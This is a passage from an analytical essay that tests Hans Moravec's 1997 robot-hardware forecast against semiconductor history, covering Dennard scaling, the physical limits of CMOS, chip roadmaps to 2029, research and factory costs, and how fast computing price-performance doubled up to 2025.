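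Moravec also mentioned switches made of single molecules, which might fit a billion times more circuitry into the same volume, and quantum computers, which then had three or four quantum bits. He thought humanlike robots would arrive without either, and he was wise not to count on them. A 2004 research roadmap forecast 50 quantum bits by 2012, which Markov cited as an example of misplaced optimism. Quantum computers are no faster than ordinary ones at sorting and many other tasks, so even a good one might barely speed up most of a robot's software.

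The improvements that sustained progress were less exotic, and most extended existing technology. Chip makers draw circuits with light, and a laser with a wavelength of 193 nanometres cannot, by the usual optical formula, draw details much smaller than 70 nanometres. They still used it for the 45- to 22-nanometre generations by computing distorted stencils that blur into the right shape. Markov recalled that researchers had once patterned materials with live viruses as a possible replacement, but the smallest details on chips shrank below the size of those viruses while the laser was still in use. Manufacturers later moved to extreme-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

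Transistors also changed shape. In the older flat design, the gate lies on top of the channel that carries the current. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, so it shuts off the current more completely. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated how much power leakage would waste in an idle Nvidia H100, a graphics chip for AI with 80 billion transistors. The chip would waste 520 watts with the leakage they cite for older transistors, and about a hundredth of a watt with FinFET leakage.

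The FinFET fits Moravec's pattern well. Researchers described it in 2000. Forecasters in the early 2000s predicted that leakage would soon dominate power use, and the FinFET then spread through the industry in the 2010s. The newest transistors go further, with a gate that surrounds the channel, now a stack of thin horizontal sheets, on all four sides.

Manufacturers also put several processors on each chip, which Moravec had foreseen, and stacked chips on top of one another. Stacking shortens wires, but Markov argued that it has limited value for speed. Because signals take time to travel, a task that needs T steps on one processor needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat array of processors, however large, and T^(1/4) on a three-dimensional one. Leaving out constant factors, the minimum for a task of 10^12 steps is 10,000 steps on a flat array and 1,000 on a three-dimensional one. Even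 that gain requires an unlimited number of layers, and real stacks have a few.

Moravec was right that new ideas would come out of the laboratory, but he picked the wrong ones. This matters for his forecast because he expected quantum switches to speed up progress, whereas the remedies that came instead mostly kept it from stopping.

### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out the rules for this in the early 1970s. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to

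C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is how often it switches each second. Suppose that a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its old size. Under Dennard's rules the voltage falls by the same factor, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant. The last column shows what happens if the voltage stays where it was.

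| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Capacitance (C) | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage (V) | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch (C × V²) | × 0.35 | × 0.7 |
| Switches per second (f) | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 |

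Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and produces the same heat. Together these gains allow 2.8 times as much switching, which is one and a half doublings. If a generation takes two years and all the extra transistors do useful work, computing capacity doubles every 16 months, while the number of components doubles every 24.

Designers in the 1990s raised clock rates faster than the scaling rules allowed. According to Horowitz (2014), they lowered the voltage more slowly than they shrank the transistors, roughly as the square root of the feature size, and raised the clock rate roughly as its inverse square. Shrinking features to 0.7 of their previous size then doubles both the clock rate and the number of transistors. Over two years this amounts to two doublings, or one every 12 months, the pace Moravec reported for the late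 1990s. This approach also doubles the power per unit area each generation. If it explains Moravec's 12 months, part of the speedup came from letting chips run hotter, which could not continue for another 30 years.

The supply voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on when its gate passes a threshold voltage, and the supply voltage has to be well above that threshold to switch it quickly. Lowering the supply therefore means lowering the threshold too, but each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold multiplies leakage by ten, even in an ideal transistor at room temperature. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, put the turning point at the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. Leakage already accounted for a significant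 part of that generation's power use, and cutting the voltage further at the same performance would have raised total power.

The gate's insulator also reached a limit at about the same time. The Shape of Code notes that it leaks badly when it is less than about seven atoms thick. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor that needed awkward cooling. Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) dates the levelling-off of clock rates to around 2005, while The Shape of Code dates it to 2007.

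The 1996 articles had predicted that progress in electronics would end in about a decade, partly because of heat. They were right about clock speed, nearly to the year. Moravec had treated the warnings as a single claim that progress would end, but clock speed stopped improving while other kinds of progress continued.

### What became of the doubling

Once the clock rate stalled, manufacturers used the extra transistors for more processors. A program only benefits if programmers can divide it among them, and Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on N processors, the program runs

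1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as on one. When 90 percent of the work is parallel, four processors make the program 3.1 times as fast, 16 make it 6.4 times as fast, and 32 make it 7.8 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast.

In 2006, Dennard and colleagues projected that over the two generations from 65 to 32 nanometres, a modest cut in voltage would let designers fit four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32 percent faster. The chip would then do 5.3 times as much work. At two years per generation, speed would double every 20 months for perfectly parallel programs, but only about every ten years for a program that runs on one processor.

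A curve of MIPS per $1,000 can therefore keep climbing after many programs have stopped speeding up. The effect on a robot depends on its software. The million edge and motion detections in Moravec's retina barely depend on each other, so thousands of processors can share them. Planning a sequence of movements may be harder to split up, because each step depends on the one before.

### How much room physics leaves

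The most obvious limit is the size of atoms. Markov put the densest possible packing at one device per nanometre, even for radical designs. Today's chips are far from this, despite the names of their manufacturing processes. In a "3-nanometre" process, the gates of neighbouring transistors are about 48 nanometres apart, according to Ho and colleagues. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that this distance would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which would fit about a quarter more gates into a row. Manufacturing problems arise long before transistors reach atomic size. At the 22-nanometre generation, the gate's insulator was already half a nanometre thick, so a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved.

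Leakage limits what designers can still gain from lower voltages. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts, but it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, a difference too small for reliable logic. Estimates of the lowest practical supply voltage range from 0.2 to 0.5 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 today. Because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, a drop to 0.5 volts would halve the energy per switch, and a drop to 0.2 would cut it twelvefold. Markov adds that circuits near the bottom of this range run slowly.

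Without lower voltages, each new generation of chips with faster clocks gives off more heat per unit of area. An H100 draws 700 watts and has a die of 814 square millimetres, so it would give off about 86 watts per square centimetre if all the heat came from the die. Two more generations with faster clocks and the same voltage would raise that to over 340.

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) for one FP16 operation and about 5,000 for reading a single bit from DRAM, so fetching one 16-bit number from main memory takes over 500 times as much energy as using it. At these rates, Moravec's target of 10^14 operations per second would take only 15 watts, but reading once a second through the 100 million megabytes of memory he thought suitable would take 4,000 watts. A battery-powered robot would have to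 leave most of its memory unread most of the time.

The lowest limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Markov puts Landauer's minimum at 2.85 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased at room temperature. Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, at least 35,000 times as much, which is a gap of 15 doublings or more. Even if each of Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second erased a thousand bits, the minimum power would be less than a thousandth of a watt.

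Real chips cannot get that close, because a bit stored with so little energy would flip at random. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate where the practical limit lies for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors today. They added up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²)

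They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per four-bit operation, and repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, which puts the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

That leaves room for 7.7 doublings in energy efficiency. The standard deviation is about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of roughly five to ten doublings. The paper reports that the energy efficiency of graphics chips had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace 7.7 doublings would take about 21 years. The estimate mainly counts the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, not trips to memory, so it is optimistic for programs that use a lot of data. But it also excludes several ways around the limit, such as reversible computing,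 which avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy, though nobody has made it work on a large scale.

Markov reported that the semiconductor industry's roadmap in 2014 projected another 10 to 20 years of Moore's law, which is five to ten doublings if each takes two years. Two calculations from basic physics allowed 150 and 600 years, or 75 and 300 doublings, but he considered them far too loose to matter for practical computers. He argued that engineers can avoid some limits once they understand the assumptions behind them, as happened with the 193-nanometre laser.

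These limits don't prevent computers from reaching Moravec's target of 10^14 operations per second, which would take about 70 watts at the H100's efficiency. They matter much more for higher targets. If Ho and colleagues' central estimate is right, a conventional chip at the efficiency limit would need about 3,400 watts for the 10^18 FLOP/s of Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking neurons, and 34 megawatts, about as much as a small town uses, for the 10^22 of their model of the cells' electrical behaviour. Arithmetic with fewer bits would lower these figures, but a forecaster who chose the higher target could not assume that continued progress in ordinary chips would make it achievable inside a robot.

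### Chip roadmaps in 2026

Another warning came in 2017, when Merritt's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that engineers working on the industry's roadmap expected traditional shrinking to end by about 2024. Shrinking has not ended, but the steps have become small. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began series production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) compares the processes that follow, including N2P, an improved version of N2.

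| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 1.07–1.10 times |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3–4% higher | 1.02–1.03 times (logic only) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 1.2 times |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | Not given | 1.06 times |
| A12 | 2029 | A16 | Higher, no figure given | Higher, no figure given |

A14 is the only full step with a published density figure. If it arrives on time, density will have grown by a fifth in two to three years. At that rate, density would take roughly a decade to double, compared with two years under Moore's law. Energy efficiency is improving faster. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects logic circuits for high-performance chips to become 2.3 times as efficient between N3P, which entered production in 2025, and A12. Efficiency would therefore double about every three years,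 though part of the gain comes from better circuit design, not the manufacturing process.

The longest public roadmap comes from imec, a semiconductor research institute in Belgium. In its 2026 edition, imec expects the distance between gates to stop shrinking in 2030, as Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports. Further gains would come from making the standard blocks of circuitry shorter. According to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, these blocks are six wiring tracks high in the N2 generation and would go down to three with a design called CFET, which stacks the two kinds of transistor that every CMOS circuit needs. Halving the height would give a one-time doubling of density, and narrower tracks would add to that.

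People who predict the end of progress have a poor record, but companies and institutes have also repeatedly missed the dates on their roadmaps. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* describes an earlier imec roadmap that had a "0.2-nanometre" process in 2036, while the new one has "0.3 nanometres" by 2038. Samsung has moved its 1.4-nanometre process from 2027 to 2029, according to International Business Times' *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process*. The semiconductor roadmap that Markov consulted once predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but they ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

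Laboratories are developing at least as many new chip technologies as they were in 1997. SemiAnalysis' *Interconnects Beyond Copper* lists complementary field-effect transistors (CFETs), new metals for wiring, and sheets a few atoms thick that might replace silicon in the transistor. Chip makers also don't always need the next tool as soon as it is ready. TSMC plans to wait until at least 2029 to use the newest, very expensive extreme-ultraviolet machines, while Intel intends to use them from 2027 or 2028.

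Much of the growth in computing per device comes from using more silicon. TSMC (2026) already joins several chips in one package with a total area of 5.5 reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. TSMC plans packages of 14 reticles for 2028, with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory, and wafer-sized systems of 40 reticles for 2029. It is also moving optical links into the package, which it says halves the energy needed to send data compared with a plug-in module on the circuit board.

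These packages address the right problem by bringing memory closer to the processor, which reduces the energy used to move data. They also keep the number of transistors per device growing. Going from 5.5 to 14 reticles multiplies the area by 2.5, while moving from N2 to A14 multiplies density by only 1.2. But a buyer has to pay for all that silicon. Smaller transistors can make each calculation cheaper, while a larger package mostly puts more calculations into one product. Speed per device can therefore rise steeply while Moravec's curve of speed per dollar hardly rises.

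## What it costs to keep the pace

Moravec believed that people would find a way past each technical obstacle if they had "sufficient financial incentive," which means somebody has to gain enough from the next doubling to pay for it. He didn't think the billion-dollar factories of 1996 threatened that incentive. He argued that cheaper plants could have made the same chips, only in smaller quantities and at a higher cost per chip, and that companies built giant plants because they had a giant market to supply. His explanation of 1996 factory prices is sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens if the cost of each doubling keeps growing faster than the chip market.

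### The research behind each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate of chip density = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They used a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year, the continuous rate that doubles density every two years. They estimated the number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. It isn't a headcount, as the OECD points out, because firms also spend research money on equipment and materials.

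Measured this way, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while density kept doubling at about the same pace. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate, and this productivity halved roughly every ten years. The size of the rise depends on which spending is counted. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found an 8-fold rise when they counted only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, and a 26-fold rise on a broader measure. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, but Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

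At the central rate, keeping density on schedule for the three decades after 1997 would take between seven and eight times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning. The lowest and highest industry-wide estimates give about four and ten times. One can also work out what would happen if the effort stopped growing. Nintil, a blog on science and progress, writes down the kind of model these results suggest, in which each doubling is harder than the last:

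growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is chip density, S is the effective number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly the work gets harder. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of about 0.2. If S had stayed at its 1997 level, the doubling time would have grown from two years to 3.4 by 2007 and about six by 2027. Density would have doubled about eight times over those 30 years instead of 15.

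Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), among other critics of the measure, argued in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as one idea. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip rather than a fixed percentage, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. The economists replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their own study concerned exponential growth. That reply is good enough for Moravec's purposes, since he counts doublings in his forecast.

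Guzey and colleagues raised more serious doubts about the spending data. They showed that four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise into a fall by half. They started with the lower figure of 8, then halved it because semiconductor research now also covers things like solar cells and sensors. They divided by four because talented engineers may have left for software companies, and halved again because old, large firms may use ideas badly. They offered this as an exercise and said they found it implausible that the true number had stayed constant. The talent adjustment is the largest, and it rests on a guess about how far the typical researcher's ability has slipped. Still, they have a point that pay is a poor guide to talent. Steve Wozniak earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, when the average male graduate earned about $20,500.

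When Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which manufacture chips or the tools for them but don't design processors, effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil takes this as agreement with the lowest industry-wide estimate, but that estimate covers 43 years, so the rise over these 20 years is much steeper. Some of it must come from TSMC's growth from a small company into the leading manufacturer over that period. The evidence that effort rose several times over is strong, but the exact multiple is very uncertain.

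Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, notes that chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970 and argues that there is little reason to expect the next doubling to need as few researchers as the first. That is a fair point, but it means that the steady growth on Moravec's chart already depended on a fast-growing research budget, so a forecaster who extends the curve is also assuming that the budget will keep growing.

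Keeping the pace took better design tools as well as money. According to The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022), a chip with twice as many transistors once took twice as many engineers to design. Design software, which spread from the 1980s, let engineers work on the upper levels of a design and leave the details to the computer. The blog estimates that without this software, Moore's law would have stalled in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors per device. Moravec had also noticed that computers were speeding up the design of new computers. As cheap workstations automated more design steps, the time needed to bring a new generation to market fell from two years to less than nine months.

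### Factories and the companies that can afford them

Chip factories have become much more expensive since the billion-dollar plant of 1996. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites a trade association's estimate of $7 billion for a next-generation factory in 2017, and TSMC's plan for a $19.5 billion plant to open in 2022. Going from $1 billion to $19.5 billion in 26 years is growth of about 12 percent a year. The paper puts the long-run figure at 11 percent, or 13 percent with the cost of developing the manufacturing process. Chip sales grew by only 5 percent a year between 1996 and 2016.

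The remaining manufacturers closed this gap by taking the market share of those that dropped out. In 2002 and 2003, 25 companies had a leading-edge factory. By 2014 to 2016 there were four: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, and GlobalFoundries then decided not to develop the next generation. If the companies had been equal in size, each survivor's market share would have grown by 14 percent a year. Together with the market's own 5 percent growth, that would have more than covered costs rising at 13 percent, but survivors can gain share this way only while they still have rivals to replace.

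Thompson and Spanuth projected that, on these trends, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032, and that a single new factory for each generation would cost as much per year as the whole industry earned. They didn't expect this to happen, but used it to argue that manufacturers would have to slow down. In 2026, TSMC, Samsung and Intel are all still preparing new processes, so the earliest of those dates looks wrong. Moravec's reading of the expensive factory as a sign of competition is less convincing now. When 25 manufacturers compete, savings in production soon lower the price of chips, but two or three manufacturers can keep more of those savings for themselves.

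Whether there is still a saving depends on a simple ratio:

cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon ÷ number of working transistors on it

For decades transistor density rose much faster than the cost of processing the silicon, and McKinsey's *Moore's law* credits this for the fall in chip costs. If a new process costs 30 percent more per unit of area but doubles density, each transistor becomes 35 percent cheaper. At the same added cost, a density increase of only 20 percent, which TSMC expects from its A14 process, would make each transistor about 8 percent more expensive.

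People in the industry have long disagreed about when the savings would run out. *Moore's Law Chips Confidence* (Kelly, 2015), written for the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of semiconductor executives. A quarter expected the benefits of Moore's law to continue for the foreseeable future, more than half thought it would cease to apply at some generation below 22 nanometres, and 16 percent thought it already had. Thompson and Spanuth expected the last rounds of shrinking to carry a price premium that only important commercial users would pay. These are opinions, not measurements of cost. If cost per transistor stopped falling, price-performance could still improve, because designers can get more work out of each transistor, but the source of most of the past gains would be gone.

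### A trend that was partly a plan

Companies spent all this money partly because they expected their competitors to. Moravec called the doubling "an industry given" that companies tried to beat if they wanted to grow, and said those that fell behind lost business. Schaller (1996) noted in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* that some people already called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Van Gerven writes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* that Moore himself came to agree, and grew more comfortable with the term once the law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

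*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) argues that the early law was a series of different laws. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because he could not find chips from those years that came close to the limit of what factories could make. He then revised the doubling time from one year to about two, partly because he expected a new kind of memory chip to leave little room for further gains from clever design. That chip failed, and the slowdown came almost at once instead of around 1980. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the forecast at the time.

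Mollick thinks Japanese competition did much to fix the pace. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme to improve chip manufacturing. For the next memory chip, the 64K, most American manufacturers tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the generation after it, and ran into delays. Japanese companies upgraded their existing 16K designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took it over. Mollick argues that before there were foreign competitors, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation. Once there were, a company lost the market if it moved too slowly or tried to jump too far ahead.

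The industry then wrote the schedule down in roadmaps. SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, began holding roadmap workshops in June 1987, according to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*. National and later international roadmaps followed. They helped because each generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials, test equipment and design software at the same time, from different companies. Suppliers who are ready two years early have no customers, while a two-year delay at one supplier holds up everyone else. Slides from 2004 on the website of JEITA, a Japanese electronics industry association, describe the popular 18-month version of Moore's law as an "unofficial schedule for introduction of new technology".

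A manufacturer that is trying to follow a trend has a strong reason to catch up if it falls a year behind. Progress may therefore return to the old trend line after a bad year, as the regression model assumes and the random walk does not. Over a few years, a forecast based on the plan could then be more accurate than the random walk suggests.

The plan offers much less protection over 30 years. It included targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, and the industry missed some badly, such as the 10 GHz processor. The plan can also change. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the final report of the international roadmap accepted that applications, rather than shrinking transistors, should now set the requirements for every chip. A shared expectation can keep an industry moving fast for decades and then collapse quite suddenly, with little warning in past data, because a company that no longer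 expects its rivals to keep up has less reason to spend billions on doing so itself.

### When the market splits

Sales of ordinary processors paid for much of this progress. Better chips attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle is now reversing. At the peak, processors improved by 48 percent a year, or about fiftyfold in ten years. Between 2008 and 2013 they improved by 8 percent a year, a rate at which performance takes nine years to double. Owners then have less reason to replace their machines, and slower sales leave less money for the next improvement. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that the usual life of a PC had gone from four years to five or six. Americans replaced their smartphones every 23 months in 2014 and every 31 months by 2018.

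Meanwhile some users move to specialised chips. The commonest is the graphics processor, or GPU. It runs at about a third of an ordinary processor's clock rate but does roughly a hundred times as many calculations in parallel. Designing such a chip has a high fixed cost, so it pays only if the maker can sell enough of them before ordinary processors catch up. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many that is:

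| Speed advantage of the special chip | Chips needed when ordinary processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The right-hand column shows why Moravec's advice to wait for ordinary processors was good in the 1990s and bad by about 2010. It also shows a cycle in which each group of users that leaves ordinary processors takes its money along, so those processors improve even more slowly, which leads the next group to leave. Thompson and Spanuth expect a fast lane for users whose calculations suit special hardware and a slow lane for everyone else. Databases, for example, would gain a lot from faster chips, but their calculations don't suit special hardware.

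Robots may or may not benefit much from specialized chips. These chips do best on work that is parallel and regular, needs few memory accesses and tolerates low precision, so they suit robot vision better than planning. Whether they are affordable depends on how many robots are made. Bringing a specialized chip made with leading-edge technology into production cost about $80 million in 2018, which is $800 per robot, most of Moravec's budget, if spread over 100,000 robots, but only $8 if spread over ten million. The first robot makers would probably do better to buy GPUs, whose development gamers and AI companies have already paid for.

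The split also makes the forecast harder to state. Moravec could draw one curve because nearly everyone used the same kind of processor. If different chips improve at different rates, $1,000 may buy his 100 million MIPS for vision many years before it buys them for other programs.

### AI money and the $1,000 machine

Thompson and Spanuth worried that the market would grow too slowly to pay for new factories, but AI has changed that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. The total for 2025 was about $196 billion, more than half of what the whole chip industry earned in 2016. On this evidence, Moravec's financial incentive is stronger than it has ever been.

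But buyers with that much money also bid against each other. Between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold, while performance per dollar improved at only 6 percent a year. It then improved quickly as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, took over. Some of the slowdown was the wait for that new generation, but the price of Nvidia's H100 still fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Buyers spent almost $19 billion on the H100 in 2025, even though Nvidia's newer GB200 gave about 75 percent more performance per dollar, probably because they couldn't buy enough of the newer chips.

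Profit margins also raise the price of computing. Google's TPU v6e, a chip it designs for its own data centres, delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favours Google, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners but not what it charges its customers, while Nvidia's price includes its relatively high margin. Still, it suggests that manufacturers can already produce computing power for much less than most buyers pay for it.

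Ordinary buyers feel this most directly through memory prices. AI chips and home computers both need DRAM, and a manufacturer short of capacity will favour the customer who pays more. In the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026, demand from AI data centres pushed up prices for PC buyers. Each doubling in the price of a megabyte cancels one doubling of progress towards Moravec's memory target, which was already the harder part to reach. High prices should eventually pay for more factories, so the setback can reverse, but it can still make a forecast for a particular decade wrong.

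None of this need slow the growth of computing in data centres, because the owners can simply spend more. The amount of computing that buyers add each quarter is

computing bought = money spent × performance per dollar

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold and performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the computing power bought each quarter rose about 40-fold. That is 5.3 doublings in less than three years, and four of those doublings came from higher spending. Moravec fixed his budget at $1,000, so only the 1.3 doublings from better performance per dollar count towards his forecast.

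Chips have become more cost-effective, but those used in data centres are still too expensive for a home robot. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016, but it also costs about 5.5 times as much. An H100 at $26,000 costs more than ten times Moravec's budget, even after adjusting for inflation. A data centre can share such a chip among many users and keep it busy all day, but the owner of a household robot would have to buy the whole chip. That owner needs a complete computer for about $1,000, and chip makers have little reason to build one while other customers will pay far more for the same silicon and memory.

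## Checking the forecast against the machines of the 2020s

Moravec expected suitable hardware "in the 2020s", and in home computers "before 2030", so his forecast cannot be proved wrong until the end of 2029. However, the machines on sale by late 2026 are enough to check progress against his curve. Home computers passed his speed target in about 2018 by the most generous measure, but they are still at least ten times too slow by the measure closest to his own.

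### Fixing the terms first

Because the results differ so much, someone who looks at the machines before choosing a measure can conclude that the forecast was either right or wrong. It is fairer to choose the dollar basis, the kind of machine and the measure in advance, following Moravec's 1997 method as closely as possible.

The US consumer price index averaged 160.5 in 1997, according to the US Inflation Calculator, and stood at 337.5 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). Moravec's budget of $1,000 is therefore equivalent to about $2,100 in late 2026. It was equivalent to about $1,580 in October 2018, $1,860 in October 2022 and $1,980 in January 2025. Limiting a modern computer to $1,000 without adjusting for inflation would make the test about twice as hard as Moravec's.

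Moravec priced complete computers, so the price of a graphics card must include the rest of the computer. The machine needn't cost exactly $1,000, because he compared speed per dollar. Its speed can be multiplied by $1,000 and divided by its price. The comparison should use retail prices, because in 2026 they could be three times the manufacturer's list price.

Moravec rated recent machines by general test programs, and the nearest modern equivalent is a desktop processor's score on a general benchmark. Graphics chips need separate verdicts for FP32 and for lower precisions because their peak speeds at different precisions aren't comparable. The target for these chips is 10^14 operations per second, counting one operation as one instruction. The conversion Grace used gives a lower target of 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which changes one verdict. The memory target is 10^14 bytes, or 100,000 gigabytes.

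### How fast computing got cheaper after 1997

Moravec's curve held up well for most of two decades. In 2015, Grace read his graph as predicting that $1,000 would buy about 2.3 million MIPS that year, which she converted to $1 per billion FLOP/s. She estimated the actual price at $3. That threefold difference is 1.6 doublings, or a delay of about two years at the pace she estimated, which is small for a forecast made 18 years earlier.

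But the graph was about to get much steeper. Grace noted that it reached the target in around 2020. Going from 2.3 million to 100 million MIPS takes 5.4 doublings, so price-performance would have had to double every 11 months or so from 2015. Every later measurement shows a slower pace than that:

| Source | Hardware | Measure | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Cheapest available, 2011–2017 | FP32 peak or Passmark | 3.0 to 4.8 years | Not given |
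| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 graphics chips, 2006–2021 | FP32 peak | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of them used in machine learning | FP32 peak | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 of them with the best value in their month | FP32 peak | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| Epoch AI, latest | AI chips bought in 2023–2025 | Peak speed × bits per number | 1.7 years | 1.4 to 2.3 |

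AI Impacts found a tenfold improvement in computing performance per dollar every 10 to 16 years, which is a doubling about every 3 to 4.8 years. Over the previous quarter of a century, a tenfold improvement had taken about four years. AI Impacts used theoretical FP32 speeds and scores from Passmark, a general benchmark. Epoch AI found a much shorter doubling time of 2.46 years for graphics chips, partly because AI Impacts followed only the cheapest hardware at each date. The closest match in Epoch AI's data is the chips that offered the most speed per dollar in their month. Their doubling time was 2.95 years, almost the same as the faster end of AI Impacts' range.

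Small samples may account for more of the disagreement. A 2019 analysis by Bergal, which Epoch AI cites, put the doubling time for graphics chips at 4.4 years with FP32 arithmetic but only 1.8 years with one form of FP16. Epoch AI suspected that the 1.8-year figure came from following the best value over time, which left only nine data points. The Median Group, another research group, had found 1.5 years, but Epoch AI discovered errors in its dataset, which the group then corrected. Based on data from 470 chips, Epoch AI considered doubling times below two years or above three years implausible.

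The faster rate for machine-learning chips may not reflect faster progress, since it is statistically indistinguishable from the rate for all 470 chips. Epoch AI also suspected that AI laboratories had moved from middling chips to better ones over the years, which would make performance rise faster among the chips they used than among the chips on sale.

The latest estimate, 1.7 years, comes from a different market and a different measure. Epoch AI divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. It multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the result. This measure includes the special circuits for AI arithmetic, which FP32 figures mostly leave out. The average is weighted by spending, so it also rises when buyers switch to chips with better performance per dollar.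 GB300s, with 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, accounted for over half of spending by the end of 2025. Someone who had kept buying H100s since early 2023 would have gained only 25 percent in performance per inflation-adjusted dollar.

Twelve quarters is also a short period, and this one includes a single large change of chip generation. Epoch AI fitted a line through all twelve quarters. Comparing only the first quarter with the last, as Farmer and Lafond did for the technologies they studied, gives a 2.5-fold increase in performance per dollar over 2.75 years, or a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

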